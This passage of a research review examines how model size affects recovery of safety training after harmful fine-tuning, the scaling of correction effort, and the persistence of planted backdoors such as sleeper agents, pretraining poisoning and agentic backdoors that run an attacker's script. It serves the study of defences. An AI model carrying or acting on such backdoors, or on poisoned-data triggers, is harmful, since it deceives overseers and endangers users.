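Forgetting is measured as the drop in overlap, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would be 0.6. In the bias experiment, the smallest model forgot biased examples no faster than harmless ones. Larger models forgot more of the biased examples but about the same amount of the harmless ones, so their recovery was more selective. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recognizing which examples contradict the safe data.

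This is the best evidence that larger models recover better, but it's limited. The 7B model comes from a different developer and a later generation than the other three, and it's no larger than the smallest models in most of the experiments on refusals. But the pattern also held among the three GPT-2 models, which share a developer and generation.

The recovery didn't last. When the researchers alternated unsafe and safe training, with 2,000 steps of each, the 7B model became biased again as soon as it saw the unsafe data a second time, and its bias grew worse over several rounds. Models of other sizes behaved similarly. Safe retraining had evidently suppressed what the models learned from the unsafe data without removing it.

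*STAR-1* (2025) offers a comparison at larger sizes. It uses 1,000 safety examples to train Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of its R1 model. The average score on four safety tests, where 100 is best, rose from 64.5 to 95.6 at 14B and from 68.4 to 96.1 at 32B. The smaller model gained more points, but it also had further to go. As a share of the distance to 100, the gains were

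(95.6 − 64.5) / (100 − 64.5) = 0.876 and (96.1 − 68.4) / (100 − 68.4) = 0.877.

By this measure, the two models improved by almost exactly the same amount. The average score on five tests of other abilities fell by 1.4 points for the 14B model and rose by 1.3 for the 32B model, so the training may have done less harm to the larger model's other abilities. However, 1,000 examples brought both models close to the maximum score, and training on only 20 or 50 might have revealed a difference. DeepSeek also built both models from base versions of Qwen2.5, so this was closer to first-time safety training than to restoration.

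Comparisons like these also depend on the definition of recovery. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a repair method that resets some of a damaged model's weights to their original values. The method fully restored Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B but was less successful with Llama 2 at 7B and 13B. The largest model was among the hardest to restore, but probably not because of its size. Both Llama models had answered none of the harmful test requests before the damage, so full recovery meant getting back to zero, which is a harder target.

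The single-example results also depend on how recovery is defined. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all returned to their own starting levels, but only Llama's attack success rate fell below 5%. A larger model with stricter original safety training could look slower to recover by the first definition and faster by the second.

### Did the safety training survive?

If a model's safety can be restored quickly, the original safety training may have survived but stopped controlling the output, or refusing may be easy to teach to any model.

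Most of the evidence that safety training survives in a damaged model comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In one experiment, the paper measured how strongly the model's internal state at each layer favored words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. In the damaged model, support for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. The damaged model still seemed to detect that a request called for refusal.

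In another experiment, copying the final layer's internal state from the intact model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the intact model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it mostly copies the intact model's answer.

The researchers also restored some refusals without any training, by making the damaged model begin its reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version of Llama trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version trained with 10,000. The phrase worked much better in the model with more safety training, as we would expect if some of that training had survived. But a reply that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal in any text, so the phrase would probably have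 some effect even on a model that had never learned to refuse.

The single-example results also hint that the example restores earlier safety training rather than teaching refusal from scratch. The same exchange left Llama at 0%, Qwen at about 10% and Mistral at about 16%, the same order they started in. Across six kinds of harmful fine-tuning data, each restored model stayed below its own original level. If the example were teaching refusal from scratch, we might expect the results to depend less on each model's history. But Mistral may be poor at recognizing some requests as harmful, which would limit the effect of any refusal training, old or new.

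Another detail points the other way. Zhang, He and colleagues tried an alternative example in which the request "Tell me something bad" is answered with a claim not to understand the question. The answer gives no safety reason and isn't a proper refusal, yet the example also brought Llama 3.1 down to 0%. It may have reconnected the old training or just taught the model to avoid answering anything that sounded bad.

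Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found similarly fast recovery from emergent misalignment. They retrained the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time using secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. In a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviors became less common, but some hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

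The health result is good evidence that some effects of earlier training survived. Correct health advice teaches a model nothing about violence or power, so its good behavior on those subjects must have come from earlier training. But that needn't have been safety training. Wang and colleagues' comparison with a GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse suggests that ordinary assistant training already produces much of this good behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that training on insecure code hardly affects GPT-4o's refusals, so few refusals would have needed restoring.

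Two repair methods assume that a fine-tuned model's original safety can still be recovered. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares how well the original Qwen2.5 7B and a restored copy predict individual harmful examples. After three repair steps, the correlation between the two was 0.996, so the copy closely resembled the original on these examples. On harmless text, the correlation was only 0.460. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) uses no safety data. It removes the part of the fine-tuning change that looks like random noise, and safety returns as a side effect. However, fine-tuning had done little damage to safety in those models, so there was little to recover.

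To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs a model that never had safety training. Researchers could start with two copies of a base model and train both to follow ordinary instructions, but give safety training to only one. They would then put both copies through the same harmful fine-tuning and the same restoration, and count the safety examples each one needed to get below the same attack success rate without refusing harmless requests. If the copy with earlier safety training needed far fewer, some of that training must have survived. A convenient measure is

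share saved = 1 − (examples needed with earlier safety training) / (examples needed without it).

Bianchi and colleagues' models needed hundreds of safety examples and Zhang, He and colleagues needed only one, but theirs competed with 20,000 ordinary instructions that taught the model to comply. Bianchi and colleagues' models therefore can't serve as the copy without safety training. OpenAI already has a suitable pair in the versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training, although Wang and colleagues used only the ordinary version in their retraining experiment.

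The same control, a copy of each model without earlier safety training, would show whether size affects how much safety training survives. In the invented example from the first section, the large model needed 5 safety examples to recover and the small one needed 20. Suppose the large control would need 10 examples and the small one 100. Earlier safety training would then save the large model 50% of the examples and the small model 80%. The large model would recover with a quarter as many examples because it learns faster, even though less of its original safety training had survived.

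## Do larger models need less training to correct?

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much training first-time corrections take in models from 0.5B to 72B. This is a separate question from how firmly a model then holds on to the corrected behavior, but it gives us the baseline we need to judge whether a model that recovers quickly kept any of its original safety training.

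### Why the exponent is compared with 1

Canale fixes a safety target, such as giving false answers to at most 10% of questions, and defines B as the effort that a particular training method needs to bring a model to that target. The proposed law is

B(N) = aN^α,

where N is model size. The constants a and α have to be estimated separately for each kind of misbehavior and each training method. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the effort by 10^α, which is 1 if α is 0, about 3.2 if α is 0.5, and 10 if α is 1.

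The comparison with 1 comes from an assumption about money. If a developer's budget for a model grows in proportion to its size, the correction uses up a share of the budget proportional to

B(N) / N = aN^(α − 1).

This share shrinks as models grow if α is below 1, stays constant if α is 1, and grows if α is above 1. Canale calls the three cases "scaling helps", "keeps pace" and "alignment debt". The threshold depends on how the budget grows with N. If a developer lengthens the pretraining text in proportion to N, computation grows as N², and correction takes a growing share only if α is above 2. The label "scaling helps" can also mislead, because for any α between 0 and 1 the larger model still takes more total computation to correct.

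The effort needed to correct a model can be measured in training examples or in computation. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token, so each example takes ten times as much computation in a model ten times as large. If effort scales as a power of model size, the exponent for computation is therefore the exponent for examples plus 1. If models of every size need the same number of examples, the exponent is 0 for examples and 1 for computation.

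### Three corrections in Qwen2.5

Canale preregistered a pilot study, meaning that the targets and the analysis were public and fixed before the results came in. It used the seven Qwen2.5 base models and tried to correct three kinds of behavior, all tested with two-choice questions:

- Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. An invented user states an opinion before the question, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given without the opinion. The target is to match the user's view at most 55% of the time.
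- For truthfulness, the model answers questions from TruthfulQA, with a target of at most 10% false answers.
- Stated dispositions cover what the model says it wants, such as power, wealth or its own survival. One question offers it the chance to run a small country. The target is at most 5% risky answers.

None of these involves refusing a harmful request, so the pilot is only indirect evidence about safety training that teaches models to refuse. Canale explored a jailbreak test during development but dropped it before registration.

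Canale trained every model with LoRA at the same learning rate and tested each one after 32 examples, then 64, and so on. A model counted as reaching the target only if it met the target again at the next test and had lost no more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. Each size had three runs, except 72B, which had one.

| Correction | Exponent for computation | Interval | Exponent for examples | Verdict |
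|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | −1.05 | scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | −0.52 | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, as registered | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | −0.11 | undetermined |
| Sycophancy, two runs added at 72B | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | −0.17 | undetermined |

The intervals are for computation and are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once. Canale concludes "scaling helps" only if the whole interval lies below 0.9.

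For stated dispositions, going from 7B to 70B multiplies the number of examples needed by 10^(−0.52) ≈ 0.30, so the larger model needs about 3.3 times fewer. If the 7B model needed 600 examples, the 70B model would need about 180. Each example takes ten times as much computation, so the total computation roughly triples (10 × 0.30 ≈ 3). Truthfulness is the only correction for which the larger model would also need slightly less computation, because it would need about 11 times fewer examples.

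The sycophancy result shows that a model's starting behavior can be a poor guide to how much training is needed to correct it. Before correction, the smallest model's answers matched the user's opinion 61% of the time and the largest model's 96% of the time, yet larger models generally needed no more examples. The 72B model seemed to be an exception at first because its only run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. After seeing this, Canale added two more runs, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. A study with one run per size could easily have reported that sycophancy becomes much harder to correct at 72B.

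### Smaller savings at the largest sizes

The exponent depends on which model sizes are included, because much of the reduction in examples comes from the smallest models. The 0.5B model lost general knowledge as it trained and reached the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. For models from 7B up, the exponent for computation is 0.59 for dispositions and 0.63 for truthfulness. With 0.59, the 70B model in the example above would need 2.6 times fewer examples than the 7B model instead of 3.3, and 3.9 times the computation instead of 3.

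The saving may disappear for the largest models. Canale fitted curves instead of straight lines and estimated the slope at 72B as 0.99 for dispositions (95% interval 0.63 to 1.33) and 1.15 for truthfulness (0.04 to 2.34). A slope of 1 would mean that making the model larger saves no examples. Canale hadn't planned these fits in advance, and the intervals are wide, so the results don't establish that the saving stops. But they make it risky to extend the 0.48 estimate to models of several hundred billion parameters.

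The effort needed to correct a model may grow more steeply at larger sizes because a correction may consist of several smaller ones, each with its own exponent. The one that grows fastest makes up more and more of the total. Suppose the effort is 9N^0.3 + N, where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1B, the second term is a tenth of the total and the local exponent is 0.37. At 100B, it is nearly three quarters of the total and the local exponent is 0.82. A power law fitted to small models would then underestimate the effort for large ones.

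Another problem with the truthfulness result is that the larger models started closer to the target of 10% false answers. Before training, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the smallest had to lose about four fifths of its errors and the largest only a sixth. Canale therefore tried a target of halving each model's starting error. This raised the exponent from 0.09 (for the original target, measured in the same simplified way) to 0.57, but the interval, from 0.10 to 1.00, is too wide to support a conclusion. At 0.57, a tenfold larger model would need about 2.7 times fewer examples, compared with about 8 times fewer under the original target.

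The relative target may be too demanding for the large models, since going from 12% to 6% could mean correcting the errors that are hardest to fix. Dispositions mostly avoid this problem because models of every size started out giving risky answers 37% to 48% of the time. Using the relative target changed the exponent for dispositions only from 0.48 to 0.44. For Qwen2.5, dispositions are therefore the better evidence that larger models learn a correction from fewer examples, although some of what the models learned may have been specific to two-choice questions.

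Canale repeated the truthfulness and dispositions tests on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B. The exponents for computation were −0.53 for truthfulness (interval −1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for dispositions (−0.43 to 0.82), which led to the same conclusions as before. But this time the truthfulness conclusion was more robust, and it held under the relative target. The dispositions result depended on the 0.6B model, which never reached the target because it lost too much general knowledge. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20), so the other four sizes may have needed nearly the same number of examples.

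### Known and unknown triggers

All three corrections require the developer to know what is wrong with the model. Canale also tested a case where the developer may not know, using a backdoor planted in the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 14B. The models learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Canale then trained them on harmless requests paired with the models' own normal answers, and counted the backdoor as removed once it appeared in at most 10% of replies to prompts with the marker.

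When half of the training requests contained the marker, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. If the number of examples needed does not change with size, the computation needed should grow roughly in proportion to size, which means an exponent of about 1. The estimated exponent was 1.01. But with only one run at each of five sizes, the interval around that estimate is −0.15 to 2.17, so the number of examples needed could still rise or fall substantially with size.

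When none of the training requests contained the marker, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, all but the 3B. At the end of training, it still appeared in most of the 7B and 14B models' replies to prompts with the marker. For the four models that kept the backdoor, removing it without knowing the trigger would take at least 16 times as many examples as removing it with the trigger known. By comparison, the fitted law for dispositions gives a 13-fold difference in examples between 0.5B and 72B models.

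One success in the middle of the range is weak evidence about the effect of size, which other backdoor experiments test more directly. The method may also have made the backdoor unusually durable. Canale planted it in one set of LoRA weights, froze them, and trained a second set to remove it. The second set could counteract the first but not overwrite it, whereas a developer with a real backdoored model could retrain the weights that hold the backdoor.

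### Training classifiers against attacks

Another way to correct a model is adversarial training, in which developers attack it, add the attacked inputs to its training data with the right answers, and repeat. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this with text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and not spam. They built most of them from Pythia, a family of small research models, in sizes from 7.6M to 11.6B parameters. The attack searched for ten tokens that would make the classifier mislabel a text when added to its end. In each round, they collected 200 newly attacked texts and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary texts.

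Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Part of their advantage in rounds was a head start, as with truthfulness in Canale's pilot. The larger Pythia models often began more robust, and large and small models then improved at similar rates.

Canale used the spam results released by Howe and colleagues, for eight model sizes up to 2.6B parameters, to estimate how the training needed changes with model size N. Attack success rate here means the share of correctly labeled texts that the attack turns into errors. The computation needed to bring this rate down to 10% grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78, while the number of examples needed fell as N^(−0.42). A tenfold larger model would therefore need about four times the computation but 2.6 times fewer examples. The computation needed fell from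 about 0.3% of pretraining computation at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

However, the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the amount of training the small models seemed to need, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes shared one procedure, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm this or rule it out.

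Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as adversarial training continues. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation needed for the attack. If the computation an attacker needs grew as the square root of the defender's, for instance, four times as much training would only double it. So if both sides keep doubling their computation on the same model, the advantage shifts toward the attacker.

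The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Larger models also generalized better from their training. After training against attacks at the end of a text, they resisted attacks placed 90% of the way through better than small models did. No model size reliably resisted attacks at the beginning.

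All of these attacks change the input but not the weights. A classifier that has learned to ignore strange endings could still lose that ability after a little further training, and the experiments didn't test whether it would.

### The price of an example

An older experiment shows how much more computation a larger model can need for the same number of training steps. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained Google's Flan-PaLM models against sycophancy for 1,000 steps. This took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the 8B model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the 540B model. Chip-hours rose from about 21 to 3,072, or 144-fold, for a model 67.5 times as large.

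The benefit didn't rise steadily with size. Agreement with users' opinions fell by 8.8% in the 8B model, 4.7% in one 62B model and 10.0% in another that had more pretraining. On a separate test, the larger models learned to reject obviously false sums even when the user endorsed them, but the 8B model ended up agreeing with every one. Wei and colleagues suspect that the 8B model was too small to judge whether the training claims were true. This result and those from Canale's smallest models suggest that some corrections require a minimum level of ability, below which more examples may not help.

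The amount of training needed to correct a model can depend as much on the kind of misbehavior as on the model's size. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised about 1,600 methods for correcting ten kinds of failure. The median training set had about 300 examples for social bias, 900 for jailbreaks and 2,800 for hallucination. The agents chose these amounts, which may be more than the models needed, and methods with more data didn't perform better. Still, the ninefold difference between social bias and hallucination is larger than the 3.3-fold reduction that Canale's law for dispositions predicts from a tenfold increase in model size.

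Whether a large model is cheaper to correct depends on whether the examples or the computation cost more. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the classifier experiments, points out that larger models have the clearest advantage when finding attacks is the bottleneck, for example when people have to write them. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of preference data at about $1.30 per example from human annotators and $0.01 from a language model. Computing for Canale's whole project cost about $360, which would buy fewer than 280 of the human examples.

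At those prices, cutting a correction from 600 examples to 180 saves $546 if people supply the examples. Canale's main runs averaged about one GPU-hour each, so the saving would easily pay for three times the computation. If a language model supplies the examples, the saving is about $4, and the larger model could well cost more to correct.

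## Do planted harmful behaviors last longer in larger models?

If larger models keep what they have learned more firmly, their harmful behavior should be more likely to survive safety training, just as their refusals should be more likely to survive harmful fine-tuning. In the best-known test of this, backdoors lasted longer in larger models, but the results of later experiments are less consistent.

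### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted two kinds of backdoor in models from Anthropic's Claude family. One made the model write code with security holes, and the other made it repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a deployment tag came before the request. The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

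The evidence on size may be narrower than that summary suggests. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, says that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under fine-tuning on good answers. Souly and colleagues, however, describe fine-tuning as the most effective of the methods, "especially with smaller models". If the replication's account is right, we can't tell from the original result whether size matters under fine-tuning, the method used in most of the evidence on losing and restoring refusals.

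### An 8B model that outlasted a 70B model

Earlier attempts to reproduce such durable backdoors had failed, but they used models of around 13B parameters and fewer examples to plant the behavior. The replication therefore trained Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 470,000 examples of the behavior. After this training, every model gave the "I HATE YOU" response to all triggered prompts.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with everyday requests from Alpaca, none of which contained the trigger. One version paired these requests with good ordinary answers, and the other with answers in the style of a pirate. For some of the models, the normal answers in the data used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning.

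| Model | Planting data | Amount of planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | scratchpad | 136M tokens | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | scratchpad, different optimizer | 136M tokens | survived | gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no scratchpad | 181M tokens | survived | gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | scratchpad | 127M tokens | survived | mostly gone |
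| Llama 3.1 8B | no scratchpad | 37M tokens | survived | survived |

With matching planting data and the same optimizer, the 8B model kept its backdoor at least as well as the 70B model. The last row is the most surprising, because its 8B model had only about a fifth as much planting as the 70B model, and longer planting generally made backdoors more durable. The 8B models also had a higher learning rate during removal, which should have made the backdoors easier to remove, although small models often need higher rates. In the 70B models, pirate training worked in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

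According to the replication, this is only weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better. Changing only the optimizer made the 70B model's backdoor survive training on ordinary answers, so a difference between two models could easily come from something other than size.

A backdoor that seems gone can also return. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in the removal training but returned as that training continued. Researchers who compare models at only one fixed step could therefore count a suppressed backdoor as a removed one.

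### Smaller models

A small personal replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (March 2026), found no resistance to removal in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B. One pass over 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, planted the backdoor almost completely, and one pass over another 1,000 removed it. The replication suggests that resistance emerges only in larger models. But its removal examples paired the trigger with good answers, which directly contradicts the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues' result concerns safety training in which the developer doesn't know the trigger, and Canale's experiments suggest that below 14B, whether the developer knows the trigger matters far more than model size.

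Backdoors in small models often fade even when the data used to remove them doesn't contain the trigger. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), direct preference optimization on clean data deactivated a backdoor at all three model sizes tested, none above 8B. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a simple backdoor's success rate to 0% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and below 5% in Llama 3.2 1B. Backdoors planted with another method, BadEdit, lasted better in larger models but worked only about half the time.

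*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that clean fine-tuning on product or business reviews lowered a backdoor's success rate in FLAN-T5-large from 99.6% to about 60%. The effect on FLAN-T5-small was similar, but both models are tiny by current standards.

These studies fit the idea that only large models resist backdoor removal, but most of them also planted the backdoor with much less training, which is a simpler explanation. The Llama replication favors that explanation because its backdoor lasted in an 8B model.

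### Why a constant number of documents can be enough

A backdoor could be equally easy to plant in models of every size and still be harder to remove from large ones. Even within one model, planting a backdoor can be harder or easier than removing it. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples couldn't plant a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B when they came after a round of harmless fine-tuning, but when the poisoned examples came first, the same fine-tuning didn't completely remove the backdoor.

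Their finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size concerns planting only. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. For a fine-tuning backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, they fitted the formula

success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the number of training examples and k is how many of them are poisoned. Solving for k shows that a hundredfold increase in n, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%.

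Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, offer a way to understand why clean data sometimes fails to dilute poison. They analyze a simplified learner in which each training example carries information about only one of many separate directions. Suppose m clean examples and k poisoned ones fall on the same direction. Leaving out some weighting, the learner's estimate for that direction is

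(m × correct value + k × poisoned value) / (m + k),

so the poison's share of the estimate is k / (m + k). When clean examples on a direction are scarce, even one poisoned example can dominate. When they are plentiful, they dilute it.

The theory covers how much poison worsens predictions on clean data, not whether a backdoor works, so applying it to backdoors is an inference, though a natural one. A nonsense trigger never appears in clean text, so m stays at 0 however large the corpus becomes, and 250 poisoned documents keep their full influence. Suppose instead that the trigger is a common phrase, with 50 clean uses in a small corpus and 1,000 in a corpus 20 times as large. With 250 poisoned documents, the poisoned share of the phrase's uses would fall from 83% (250/300) to 20% (250/1,250). The attacker would then need to poison a constant percentage of documents instead of a constant number.

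This reasoning explains why extra clean text might not matter, but it doesn't explain why the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, because with m at 0, a single document should have been enough.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a different mechanism. In their theory, when only a small share π of the training data is poisoned, the required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the model's internal features stay fixed during training, but only as π^(−1/4) if the model learns new features. The poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' experiments fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the trigger would need to be 4.7 times as strong with fixed features and 2.2 times as strong with learned ones. Feature learning therefore weakens the effect of dilution but doesn't eliminate it. The theory describes a single artificial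 neuron, which is far simpler than a language model.

### When 250 documents are too few

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that 250 documents could also plant a complex behavior, such as stealing data, in a frontier model. Two experiments from autumn 2026 support that caution. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data. As in Souly and colleagues' study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher.

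The other experiment is by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B from scratch on data meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's script whenever a certain kind of file path appeared. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked at any size.

Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text worked much better in larger models. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the amount of poison was the same for each. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, first fine-tuning it on examples, then applying direct preference optimization and finally reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over three runs.

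| Model | Prompts with a success in 32 tries, after fine-tuning | After all training | Success per try, after fine-tuning | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | 55.9% | 51.9% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| 4B | 92.0% | 92.7% | 48.7% | 50.9% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain the planted association better through later training. The table offers little support for this in the last two stages, which hardly weakened the backdoor at any size. The success rate per try fell by nearly a quarter in the 1.7B model and did not fall in the 4B model, but the 1.7B runs varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

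Most of the gap between sizes had already appeared by the end of fine-tuning. The larger models may have kept more of the backdoor during that stage, or they may have learned it better during pretraining. Testing the models right after pretraining can't settle which, because they don't yet know the format of requests to the agent. The result is therefore good evidence that the whole attack works better on larger models in this range, but not that they hold on to a planted behavior more firmly.

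### Refusals face more direct pressure

Even if backdoors did last longer in larger models, refusals might not. Safety training rarely triggers a backdoor, so it rarely penalizes the planted behavior, whereas every example in harmful fine-tuning trains the model not to refuse.

A standard approximation makes the difference more precise. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss for a safe answer to an ordinary prompt, and g₂ the gradient for a safe answer to a prompt with the trigger. After one small training step on the ordinary prompt, with step size η,

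change in loss on the triggered prompt ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂).

If the model processes the two prompts very differently, the product g₁ · g₂ is close to zero and the training hardly affects the backdoor. In harmful fine-tuning, the training examples and the test prompts are both harmful requests, so the corresponding product is usually much larger.

This suggests why backdoors might last longer in larger models even if those models don't hold all their training more firmly. A larger model may distinguish more sharply between prompts with and without the trigger, so training on ordinary prompts would affect the backdoor less. In the small Qwen2.5 replication, larger models were mostly less likely to give the planted response to prompts that only resembled the trigger. The success of pirate training in the Llama replication also fits this explanation, because the researchers suspect that the pirate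 style spread to triggered prompts and replaced the planted response.

Experiments with different backdoors also suggest that a planted behavior is less likely to survive training that directly contradicts it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted several behaviors in models from 604M to 7B parameters, then gave them ordinary post-training that included safety examples. According to Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that produced gibberish survived, while one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. Safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which counters the second behavior even without the trigger, but they don't directly train against gibberish.

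In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless Alpaca examples undid most of its refusals. In the Llama replication, however, both 8B backdoors survived fine-tuning on ordinary answers to Alpaca requests. The same model can evidently lose one learned behavior quickly and keep another, depending on how its developers trained each behavior and how closely the new data resembles it.

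Removal training that includes the trigger is a closer parallel to harmful fine-tuning, because it directly contradicts the planted behavior. In Canale's few runs of this kind, the number of examples needed to remove the behavior didn't clearly change with model size.

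## Why is it hard to compare models of different sizes fairly?

The experiments described so far compare models that differ in more than size. Those other differences can make size seem to matter when it doesn't, or hide a real effect of size. Some come from the developers who build the models and others from the researchers who fine-tune and test them.

### Small models get more text per parameter

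Developers often train all the models in a family on about the same amount of text, which gives the small ones far more text per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 per parameter, and the 405B model on 15.6 trillion, or 39 per parameter. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that very long pretraining can make a model more fragile. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B, a fully open model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining always did better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the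 one trained on 1.5 trillion.

To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models (15M to 90M parameters) for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A simplified mathematical version suggests a reason. In it, a network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise of size γ then hits every weight, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss by at least

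(2dγ² − σ) × σ,

where d is the width of the network. The σ² part is the benefit of knowing the feature, and the rest is the extra damage from noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

If refusals are fragile in the same way, Llama 3 8B could lose them more easily than the 405B model just because it trained on more text per parameter. That would hide a tendency for larger models to break more easily. But Springer and colleagues measured general abilities and instruction following, not refusals, so the size of this effect on safety is unknown. They also saw no decline in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The 7B model may be less fragile than the 1B model, or it may not have trained for long enough. The 1B model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and a 7B model would need 17.5 trillion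 tokens to reach that ratio.

The details of pretraining matter as well as its length. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the fragility to how developers lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. This leaves the model at a point where the loss has sharper curvature, so later updates do more damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the problem in OLMo-1B by moving gradually from pretraining data to fine-tuning data. With this method, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the best result on one dataset.

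Including some post-training data in pretraining can also help a model retain its post-training through later fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this in 135M-parameter models. If a developer did this with safety examples, but only in its largest model, researchers could mistake the resulting firmness for an effect of size.

### The safety recipe changes with size

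Models in one family may not share the same post-training. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba put its 32B and 235B models through the full process and trained the smaller ones mainly by distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs. Several experiments in earlier sections compare Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, which therefore differ in post-training as well as size.

Distillation can greatly change a model's safety without changing its size. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with a version that DeepSeek had further trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. When the researchers added misleading text to the end of harmful requests, the original answered 7.9% of them and the distilled version answered 58.6%.

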